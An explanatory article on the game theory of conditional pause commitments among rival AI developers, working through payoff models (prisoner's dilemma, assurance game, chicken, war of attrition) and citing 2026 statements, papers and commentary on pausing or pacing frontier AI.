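# Game theory of conditional pause commitments among rival AI developers

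## What a conditional pause commitment is

A conditional pause commitment is a promise by a developer of advanced artificial intelligence to stop or slow its work if a stated condition holds. For example, a company might promise to halt once its model can do a certain kind of harm, or if its competitors halt too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when such promises would change what companies do.

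Employees of the leading AI companies described the underlying problem in their July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Yet they said each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the whole frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time. The day after publication, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The list later grew to 1,386.

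The commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies endorsed the statement. It also reproduces a rough count of signatories: 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories are a small but senior minority.

One critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had written in his comment on the statement that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. These remarks are compatible, because a company can be free to stop and still have good reason not to if stopping alone would make it lose its position without reducing the danger.

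### Four kinds of promise

People who argue about "a pause" often have different promises in mind. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause with China while an opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral one.

The simplest pause commitment is an unconditional promise to stop. Anthropic made a limited one on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported no condition about rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the label SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that companies should stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* quotes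 his definition and disputes his argument against that view.

A risk-conditional promise has the form "we stop if a model reaches this danger level". According to the protest group Stop the AI Race, whose account SFist (2026) published, Anthropic had committed to pause if its AI became too dangerous but dropped that commitment in February 2026.

The same group demanded a rival-conditional promise, in which every chief executive would commit publicly to a pause "if every other lab does the same". An interviewer at Davos had already asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. He replied "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026), but did not promise that his company would pause. *Open Thread 424*, a blog post from March 2026, describes him as having agreed informally and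 in principle. SFist objected to the word "every" because it includes all Chinese companies, whose agreement seemed to the outlet impossible to get.

The last kind is a risk-conditional commitment with an exception for rivals. A developer might promise to halt training once its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, unless a competitor already has a more capable model and has not halted.

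The differences come out if one asks in which situations each promise obliges its maker to stop.

| Promise | Danger level reached, rivals pause | Danger level reached, rivals race ahead | Level not reached, rivals pause | Level not reached, rivals race ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Risk-conditional | Stop | Stop | Free | Free |
| Rival-conditional | Stop | Free | Stop | Free |
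| Risk-conditional with rival exception | Stop | Free | Free | Free |

An unconditional or risk-conditional promise can leave a developer paused while its competitors race. The other two avoid this, which makes them commercially attractive, but they do so by releasing everyone from the obligation to pause in the second column, where the models are dangerous and somebody is still racing.

Some pauses combine unilateral and conditional elements. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others do not follow. The company accepts the disadvantage of pausing alone, but only for a limited time. Irving also denies that a conditional pause is strictly easier to get from a company than an actual one. A company that stops on its own can define the stop to suit its own teams and projects. A company that promises to stop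 when others do has promised to act later on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which in his view is not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on. This seems right about how hard the promise is to carry out, but a company may still find a conditional promise easier to sign because it requires nothing today.

### Pausing and pacing

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the July signatories called only for the ability to brake if the need arises, not for a stop or a pause. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

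*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines pausing and pacing precisely, using a model in which each of two firms chooses a development speed from zero to one at every moment. A firm races at speed one and pauses at speed zero. Pausing keeps the firm's capability where it is, and the firm can resume development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate between zero and one. If that rate is 0.4, a firm that has just reached the limit of what is safe can pace by moving at 0.4, which keeps it level with safety work. A firm that has overshot the limit has to go slower than 0.4 to get back to it, and a full pause is the fastest way. A pause can therefore be one stage in a policy of pacing. In the model, systems beyond the safe limit continue to generate risk during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

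### The coordinated pausing scheme of 2023

Researchers proposed a conditional pause well before the 2026 debate. In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recalls. That September, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a five-step scheme that tied the pause to evidence of danger instead.

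1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these evaluations, its developer pauses further training of that model, pauses the development and deployment of similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure, directly or through the public or a third party, and pause their own work on similar models.
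4. During the pause the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds, which might sensibly sit higher than the danger threshold that set off the pause.

The third step is the new one. It requires a developer to pause because of what another developer's model can do, so nobody pauses alone if everyone complies.

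Alaga and Schuett described four ways of running the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, or each appoint the same auditor and agree to pause whenever any model fails that auditor's tests, or the law could require them to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor came closest to being both desirable and feasible, and wanted legal requirements eventually. In a survey of 51 experts that they cited, 93% agreed that developers should pause on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But they conceded that no empirical evidence yet supported the benefits they expected, and they left open where the danger threshold should lie and what makes one model "similar" to another.

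They also saw that competitors might abuse it. A company in the lead could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold the others back, and a company that had fallen behind could want a pause to catch up. Analyzing whether such a scheme would work among self-interested companies requires some vocabulary.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, the players are whoever makes the choices, here two rival developers. A strategy is a player's complete plan for every situation that might come up. If there is only one decision to make, "pause" is a strategy. Over a longer contest, a strategy might be "pause for as long as the rival pauses, and race from the day the rival resumes development". A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, counting everything that player cares about, including profit and whatever fear of a catastrophe the company's leaders feel.

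Two developers with two choices each can produce four outcomes. The usual labels for one player's payoffs are T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker's payoff).

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | R | S |
| **Developer races** | T | P |

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0 for both companies. If its rival pauses, a company gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both companies race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

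Now suppose that racing alone carries enough risk of disaster to bring T down from 5 to 2. The best answer to a pausing rival is then to pause (3 against 2), while the best answer to a racing rival is still to race (1 against 0), so neither strategy is dominant. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has two, since a company that switched would drop from 3 to 2 if both were pausing and from 1 to 0 if both were racing. The payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the companies reach.

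All this assumes a one-shot game, in which the players choose only once, but AI developers face the choice again with every new model. In repeated play, a company can base its next choice on what its rival did last, which changes the calculation. With the first set of numbers, if both companies have been pausing and one starts racing, it gets 5 that round instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the rival then races in every later round, the company that broke the pause gets 1 each time instead of 3. A single round of retaliation therefore cancels the gain, provided the company cares about the next round as much as the present one. It may not, and there may not be a next round if one company's lead becomes decisive.

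### Why a promise between rivals needs analysis

Companies keep ordinary business promises largely because courts can enforce them. A company that only announces a conditional pause has no contract with its competitors, so they cannot sue it for breach. Developers could sign a contract, as in one version of the 2023 scheme, but Alaga and Schuett note that in many jurisdictions it is hard to force a party to perform. The company can breach and pay the penalty. A fine deters a company from racing while its rival pauses only if the fine is larger than T minus R, the company's gain from breaking its word. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue for this reason.

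Competition law is also an obstacle, since a pact between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. Alaga and Schuett mention that each developer could instead commit independently, without discussing it with the others, which may avoid the antitrust problem but leaves no contract between them.

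In most cases a promise will hold only if its maker still wants to keep it when the time comes. Suppose a developer promises "we stop if they stop", and the rival stops. The developer now compares R, its payoff if both stop, with T, its payoff if it races while the rival has stopped. If T is larger, it will prefer to race, even if it was sincere when it made the promise, and a rival that foresees this will not stop in the first place. The hard case for a risk-conditional promise comes when the danger level is reached while the rival is racing. The developer then compares S, its payoff if it stops alone, with P, its payoff if both race.

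If two companies each sincerely promise to stop when the other stops, but neither stops first, both keep racing without breaking their promises. They lack a shared signal that it is time to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the July statement: it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is a technical term meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

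Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, which is a game with the payoff ranking T > R > P > S. Axios argues that everyone may be safer slowing down together, which supports R > P, and that whoever slows alone risks defeat, which supports P > S. But a prisoner's dilemma also requires T > R, meaning that a company would rather race past a paused rival than pause alongside it, and Axios' reasons leave that open.

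## Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game or chicken

Whether T exceeds R depends largely on how dangerous it is to race alone. Take two equally strong companies. Each gets 10 if both pause, and also 10 if both race, since neither gains ground on the other. A company that races alone gets 16 and leaves its rival with 4. But racing may cause a catastrophe that leaves both companies with nothing. The chance of this is zero if both pause, p1 if one company races and p2 if both do. Multiplying each payoff by the chance that no catastrophe happens gives:

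- T = 16 × (1 − p1)
- R = 10
- P = 10 × (1 − p2)
- S = 4 × (1 − p1)

The factor (1 − p1) appears in both S and T because a company that pauses alone still suffers if its rival has the accident. The numbers 16, 10 and 4 are only illustrative. Changing only the two risks can produce four different games.

| p1 | p2 | T | R | P | S | Best answer if the rival pauses | Best answer if the rival races | Game |
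|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 10 | 8 | 3.6 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 10 | 5 | 2.4 | Pause | Race | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.2 | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | Race | Pause | Chicken |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 10 | 2 | 2.4 | Pause | Pause | Pausing is dominant |

When the risk is low, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race and get a payoff of 8, although both would get 10 if they paused. In a single round, neither would keep a promise to pause if the other paused.

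With risks of 40% and 50%, the companies are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If its rival pauses, a company now prefers to pause too, for a payoff of 10 instead of 9.6. It therefore already wants to keep the promise "we stop if they stop", and the remaining difficulty is whether it can count on its rival to stop.

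Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The worst outcome here is for both companies to race, so a company that knows its rival will race prefers to pause and get 2.8 rather than 2. But it would much rather race while its rival pauses and get 11.2. In each of the game's two stable outcomes, one company races while the other pauses. With these payoffs, a company does better to pause only if it thinks the chance of its rival pausing is below 40%, so a firm promise by the rival to pause makes racing more attractive.

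With risks of 40% and 80%, pausing is better for each company whatever its rival does, so both would pause without a conditional promise.

### Where one game turns into another

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at the point where R, the payoff from pausing together, equals T, the payoff from racing past a paused rival. Here R is 10 and T is 16 × (1 − p1), where p1 is the risk of racing alone, so the two are equal when p1 = 1 − 10/16 = 0.375. A company would race past a paused rival only if it put that risk below 37.5%.

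The risk when both race, p2, matters only to a developer whose rival is racing. Pausing is then better if 4 × (1 − p1) exceeds 10 × (1 − p2), which happens when p2 is above 0.6 + 0.4 × p1. If racing alone carries a 30% risk, the game becomes chicken only if the second racer raises the total risk above 72%. That is a large increase, since two companies with independent 30% chances of causing a catastrophe would produce a combined risk of only 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

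With independent accidents and these payoffs, the game is never chicken. It is a prisoner's dilemma when each company's own risk is below 37.5% and an assurance game when that risk is between 37.5% and 60%. Above 60%, both companies pause. Chicken can arise only if a race between two companies is more dangerous than two separate projects, for example because companies in a close race skip tests they would otherwise do.

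### How sure a company must be of its rival

Even in an assurance game, both companies may race. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. With the payoffs in the second row of the table, pausing is worth 10q + 2.4(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 9.6q + 5(1 − q). Pausing is better only if

q > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)) = 2.6 / (2.6 + 0.4) = 0.87, approximately.

A company needs to be about 87% sure that its rival will pause before pausing is worthwhile, because it loses 2.6 if it pauses alone but only 0.4 if it races while its rival pauses.

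A joint pause is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since each company gets 10 instead of the 5 it would get if both raced. Joint racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game like this one means that racing is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival equally likely to pause or race. At those odds, pausing is worth 6.2 on average and racing 7.3. Two companies can therefore both want a joint pause, both know that it would be stable, and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will pause.

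The confidence required falls as the danger rises. If racing alone carries a 50% risk instead of 40%, with p2 still at 50%, the required confidence drops from 87% to 60%. If p2 also rises to 70%, it drops to 33%, and pausing becomes the risk-dominant choice. A company whose risk estimate is only just above 37.5% needs to be almost certain that its rival will pause, because R − T is then close to zero.

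Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to states, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Donald Trump, rejected an agreement with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He added that slowing down would hand China "the whole ball game". In the formula's terms, he thinks q is low and S is very bad. A prisoner's dilemma requires that the United States would keep racing even if China had verifiably stopped, and neither of his claims implies that.

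### The dispute over which game it is

Like Axios, Exame's *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a Brazilian column whose title means "nobody brakes alone", describes a prisoner's dilemma. It calls accelerating the dominant strategy for AI companies, however much each executive believes in the risks. It argues that a company that brakes alone loses customers, talent and capital, perhaps for good, while nobody falls behind if all accelerate. As with Axios, these reasons support P > S but do not establish T > R.

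*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, disputes the assumption that T > R. It begins with nuclear weapons as an example of a true prisoner's dilemma. Building them costs a country 1 and lets the first country that has them take 2 from its opponent. A lone builder gains 1 and its opponent loses 2, but if both build, the weapons cancel out and each country loses 1. The essay then gives the AI race a different payoff, which is doom for everyone if the winner fails to align its system, that is, to make it pursue the goals its makers intend.

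Suppose winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, a joint pause is worth zero because nothing changes, and the winner's system is misaligned with probability p. A lone racer can then expect (1 − p) × W − p × D, which is worse than a joint pause when p exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How badly the loser of the race fares does not affect the threshold. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and concludes that a pause agreement should be possible by the AI companies' own judgment.

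The 37.5% threshold is so much higher because it is calculated with a catastrophe payoff of zero, no worse than bankruptcy. If the payoff were −44, the game would become an assurance game at 10%.

But developers may still be unable to reach an agreement that is possible in this sense. At exactly 10% in the essay's example, T equals R, and a developer would need to be certain that its rival will pause before pausing itself. If losing is as bad as winning is good, pausing becomes risk-dominant only at a probability of about 18%. Between 10% and 18% the race is a stag hunt, but a developer with no idea what its rival will do should still race. The essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part.

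*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, had already found that one model can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In the model, two countries each choose between baseline and accelerated development. The country that arrives first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 1.6 before subtracting c, so c = 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and c = 2 produces an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's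 dilemma between the United States and China and likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Neither the essay nor the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues can produce a game of chicken. In the RAND model, the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and in the essay, only the winner's system can cause doom. Since a second racer adds no danger, racing is always the better response to a rival that races. The assumption that a second racer adds no danger is doubtful if competition itself makes developers careless.

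### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before two states would each halt work on artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, if the winner of the race keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W now stands for the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. A winner that paused never loses control, while one that raced does so 15% of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

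Racing also improves a state's chances of winning. Between two evenly matched states, if the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 from a mutual pause. Racing and pausing therefore have equal expected payoffs when C is about 1.6 if the rival pauses, and about 8.9 if the rival races.

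These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. If the harm from a catastrophe (C) is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race ("Preemption"). From 1.6 to 8.9 they are in an assurance game ("Trust"), and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). By the paper's formulas, a state in the Trust world needs to be 79% sure its rival will pause if C is 2, but only 20% sure if C is 5.

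The fourth world, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. A leader that would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice pauses even if the other races. Pausing then lowers its chance of winning to about 81%, but any win is safe. Racing would give it about the same chance of a safe win (0.95 × 0.85), with a greater risk of catastrophe. The laggard has a real chance of winning only if it races, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9.

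Roussel and colleagues associate a close contest with racing, but an article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because cooperation can help both superpowers get transformative AI at around the same time and so preserve the balance of power. The formulas in the moratorium paper partly support this. A mutual pause is easiest to sustain between equals, where it requires a C of 1.6 instead of 3.9. But if C is too low, equals both race, whereas if one state has a wide lead, only the laggard races.

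Pausing in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete halt, since a state that pauses can still win. The thresholds for a complete halt might be quite different. The model also assumes a single decision and agreement about the size of C. The algebra applies to companies as well as states, but a company would have its own values for C and W.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as evidence that governments' estimates of C are rising. This evidence is weak because none of it gives a value of C to compare with 1.6 or 8.9, and because Trump has since revoked the order, as Exame mentions. Their companion essay, *The Selfish Moratorium*, says that the threshold has not necessarily been crossed, and that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they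 lose by racing.

Martin and Kelly (2026) call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, November). This could mean that pausing is best whatever the other side does, or only that it is best if the other side pauses too. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Verification would matter much less if each state wanted to pause regardless of the other, so their argument better fits the second reading, an assurance game.

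### What the disagreement turns on

All these models depend on the ratio of the risk to the value of winning, so a large enough prize outweighs almost any risk. If a company that raced alone got 40 instead of 16, the game would become an assurance game at a risk of 75% instead of 37.5%. The Associated Press has reported Trump's repeated claim that the nation that leads on AI "wins", which suggests a prize of this kind.

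ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to think the prize for racing alone is smaller. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. Developers that rely on following the leader gain less ground when the leader slows down. If racing alone brought 13 instead of 16 and pausing alone brought 7 instead of 4, the confidence each side needs that the other will pause in the assurance game would drop from 87% to 27%. The argument is weaker for leading American companies, which are closer in capability and compete for the same customers, so a company that paused alone would probably lose more than the United States would.

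The benefits of pausing together are also open to dispute. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares global AI competition to a stag hunt because countries can gain more from cooperating than from working alone, which raises R. But companies might find a joint pause worse than a joint race, since a pause delays products they could sell. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such payoffs in each round of its game, with T at 2.4, P at 2, R at 1 and S at 0.6. The formula with 16, 10 and 4 cannot produce this ranking, called deadlock, because racing together never gives a higher payoff there than pausing together. Over the whole experimental game, two players who always choose safety expect 59 each. Two who never choose it each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair once the risk of disaster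 passes about 13%.

A larger disagreement concerns whether stopping makes anyone safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a developer that faces the same probability of total loss whether it waits or races. Waiting then offers no protection, so the size of the risk does not affect the decision. The same holds in the formula if a third company keeps racing and holds the risk at some level p whatever the other two do. Every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so racing remains the better choice for both companies at any risk short of certainty. The argument fails if only these two companies could cause the catastrophe, because a joint pause then removes the danger. Who has to take part in a pause can therefore matter more than the size of the risk.

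*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium even after counting catastrophic risks, partly because nobody can escape those risks. But a risk that nobody can escape explains only why everyone would be better off pausing together. For acceleration to be the only equilibrium, a developer must also gain by racing past a restrained rival, and a shared risk makes that less likely. The paper adds that actors treat falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible future one, which means they give catastrophe less weight than it has in the essay or the moratorium model.

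Claims about companies differ most clearly from the models of states in who bears the loss. *The Selfish Moratorium* emphasizes that uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer along with everyone else. Exame calls the risk an externality, a cost that falls on third parties. Both can be right, because there is more than one kind of catastrophe. Human extinction would kill executives and shareholders too, but an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help might kill a great many people and leave the chatbot's developer in business. Even if damages bankrupted the company, shareholders would lose only their investment.

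Suppose racing alone carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and racing together a 60% risk. A company that bears the whole loss has payoffs of 8 for T, 10 for R, 4 for P and 2 for S, which is an assurance game. A company that bears half the loss will act as if the risks were 25% and 30%. T rises to 12, P to 7 and S to 3, and the company is back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology is as dangerous as before. Exame's claim that it makes no difference how much executives believe in the risks is therefore plausible for disasters that mostly hurt other people, but much less so for disasters that would kill the executives too. A liability law that made companies pay for more of the harm they cause could move them from the prisoner's dilemma toward the assurance game, but only if the harm leaves survivors who can sue and the company can afford to pay.

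## Pausing as a war of attrition

In one-shot chicken, two companies decide once whether to race or pause, but real developers can delay the decision. A company that would rather pause than race forever may still race for another month, hoping its rival will pause first. If both companies think this way, they are in a war of attrition, in which continuing harms both and the first to yield loses the prize.

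Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain how animals settle contests without fighting. Two animals display at each other, and the one that keeps going longer gets the territory or the mate. Both lose the same amount of time and energy, because the contest ends when one gives way. Economists have since used the game to study subjects including labor strikes, competition between technological standards and firms' exit from declining industries (Decamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti).

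### How long the contest lasts

Suppose that each of two identical companies loses 1 unit of payoff for every month it races, and that the company still racing when the other pauses ends up 12 units better off than the one that paused. No fixed plan is stable if both companies follow it. If both planned to race for exactly four months, either could win by racing slightly longer. If both planned to race for more than six months, each would expect to lose more than its even chance of the prize is worth, and would do better to pause at once.

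Each company therefore has to be unpredictable. Let h be the rate per month at which the rival yields. Holding out costs 1 a month and brings in 12h a month on average. If 12h were more than 1, the company would never yield, and if it were less than 1, the company would yield immediately. It is willing to yield at any moment only if the two are equal:

h = running cost / prize = 1/12

Each developer yields at a rate of 1/12 a month, so together they yield at a rate of 1/6 a month, and the first pause comes after six months on average. Half of such contests end within about four months, but 14% last more than a year.

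On average, neither company gains anything. Each has an even chance of winning 12, which is worth 6, but expects six months of costs, which also total 6. Maynard Smith remarked that rational players would agree to toss a coin instead. Each company would then expect to gain 6, because neither would bear the costs of a contest.

In other equilibria, one player yields at once because it expects the other to hold out. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) gives the general conditions under which these equilibria exist.

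A larger prize makes the contest longer. If the prize is 24 instead of 12, each company yields at a rate of 1/24 a month and the first pause comes after a year on average. The expected gain is still zero, because the extra costs use up the whole increase. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a related effect of large prizes in a different kind of model. Above a critical market size, firms race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

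A shared risk of catastrophe can shorten the contest, because each month of racing then brings an expected loss on top of the money spent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the race destroys both companies, that a pause by either one ends the danger, and that the company that pauses first still has a business worth 50. Each company now loses 2 per month of racing, 1 in money and 1 in expected loss from the risk (2% of 50). Each yields at a rate of 2/12 a month, and the first pause comes after three months on average. With a 4% monthly risk, it comes after two. The chance of a catastrophe before anyone pauses still rises from 5.7% to 7.4%, because the shorter wait only partly offsets the higher monthly risk.

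If the winner keeps racing and is just as dangerous alone, yielding protects no one. The risk then gives developers no additional reason to yield, and with a prize of 12 the average wait is again six months.

### Why the weaker company should yield first

Now suppose that racing costs the weaker company 2 a month and the stronger company 1, while the prize is 12 for both. In the equilibrium with random yielding, each company yields at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between holding out and yielding. The weaker company is willing to hold out only if its rival yields at a rate of 2/12 a month, while the stronger one needs a rate of only 1/12. The stronger company therefore yields twice as fast, which seems absurd.

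Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, avoids this result by adding a small chance that a player never stops. The longer a company keeps racing, the more likely it seems to be such a player. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand. At the rates above, the weaker company would conclude after about 41 months that its rival will never stop, but the stronger one would need 83 months to conclude the same about the weaker. The weaker company would have to give up first, so it has little reason to enter the contest. In equilibrium it yields immediately about 97% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the chance that a player never stops approaches zero.

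In Myatt's own model, each player knows how much it values the prize but not how much its rival does. The player that looks weaker beforehand yields at once, even if it values the prize more. This gives companies a reason to look determined. But if the chance of facing a player that never yields is not tiny, the weaker-looking player yields quickly rather than instantly, and two players that look nearly equal still fight. The result is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of a company that is far behind than that of two leading companies with similar AI models.

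Even an irrelevant difference can settle a contest if both sides can see it. Maynard Smith cites an experiment in which a male baboon avoided conflict with another male that had met a female 15 minutes before he did. When the experimenter reversed the roles with a second female, the male that met her first again kept her. Announcements are less useful because, as Maynard Smith points out, if they could settle contests, every contestant would announce that it will go on forever.

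Some laboratory evidence suggests that weaker players leave first. In *War of Attrition*, participants played 3,800 contests like those in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), where each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. The less efficient firms tended to leave the market, and their exit times were reasonably close to the model's predictions. However, the contests did not involve any risk of catastrophe.

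### Pausing from behind

In a war of attrition, the weaker company yields to avoid spending resources on a contest it expects to lose. According to the argument for "pausing from behind", it should also yield because a company that cannot win is better off losing to a leader that has had time to make its system safe.

Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the laggard, losing to a leader that avoids catastrophe is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the laggard races, the leader hurries and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If there is no catastrophe, the laggard then has a 5% chance of winning. If the laggard pauses, it gives up that chance, but the leader slows down and the risk falls to 20%. Racing is worth 0.7 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40) = 30.1 to the laggard and pausing is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, so the laggard does better by pausing.

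This advantage is fragile. It disappears if the laggard's chance of winning is above about 9.5%, if the leader's extra time reduces the risk only to 25%, or if losing is worth 10 to the laggard instead of 40. Losing might be worth that little if the laggard would go bankrupt or distrusts what the leader would do with its power.

The leader has to cooperate too. It must be able to see that the laggard has stopped, expect to stay ahead even if the laggard starts again, and want to use its lead to work on safety. If there are more than two companies, every company close behind the leader has to pause, because even one pursuer is enough to keep the leader rushing.

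The strongest objections concern how AI progress works. If capabilities advance in jumps, a laggard may reasonably hope for a lucky breakthrough, and a leader that fears one will not slow down. If making advanced systems safe is very difficult, a few extra months may barely reduce the risk. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues produced the opposite pattern. The leader paused while the laggard raced, because racing was the laggard's only real chance of winning. I therefore expect pausing from behind to work only if the laggard's position is nearly hopeless and it can tolerate the leader's victory.

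### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the argument some formal support. In its model, two equal firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk disappears only when both have stopped, after which they continue to earn money from the technology they already have. Fudenberg and Koh say that the model may also apply to states.

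A firm wants to continue as long as the proportional increase in its profits from better technology exceeds the risk of disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology never advances beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival's technology was frozen. A firm that stops there does not fall behind, because its rival stops right after it. The technology also advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

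Sometimes one firm stops well before the ceiling, which makes the other stop earlier too. In one example, market shares depend heavily on who has the better technology, and the ceiling is at 4.3 on the model's technology scale. The model's formulas imply that if one firm stops at 2, the other stops at about 2.6, because it then has about three quarters of the market and would gain little by going further. Fudenberg and Koh find that with these payoffs one firm does choose to stop first. If market shares are half as sensitive to technology, that firm prefers to continue to the ceiling. Stopping first is similar to pausing from behind, except that the early stopper falls behind by stopping, and its rival never has to worry that it will restart.

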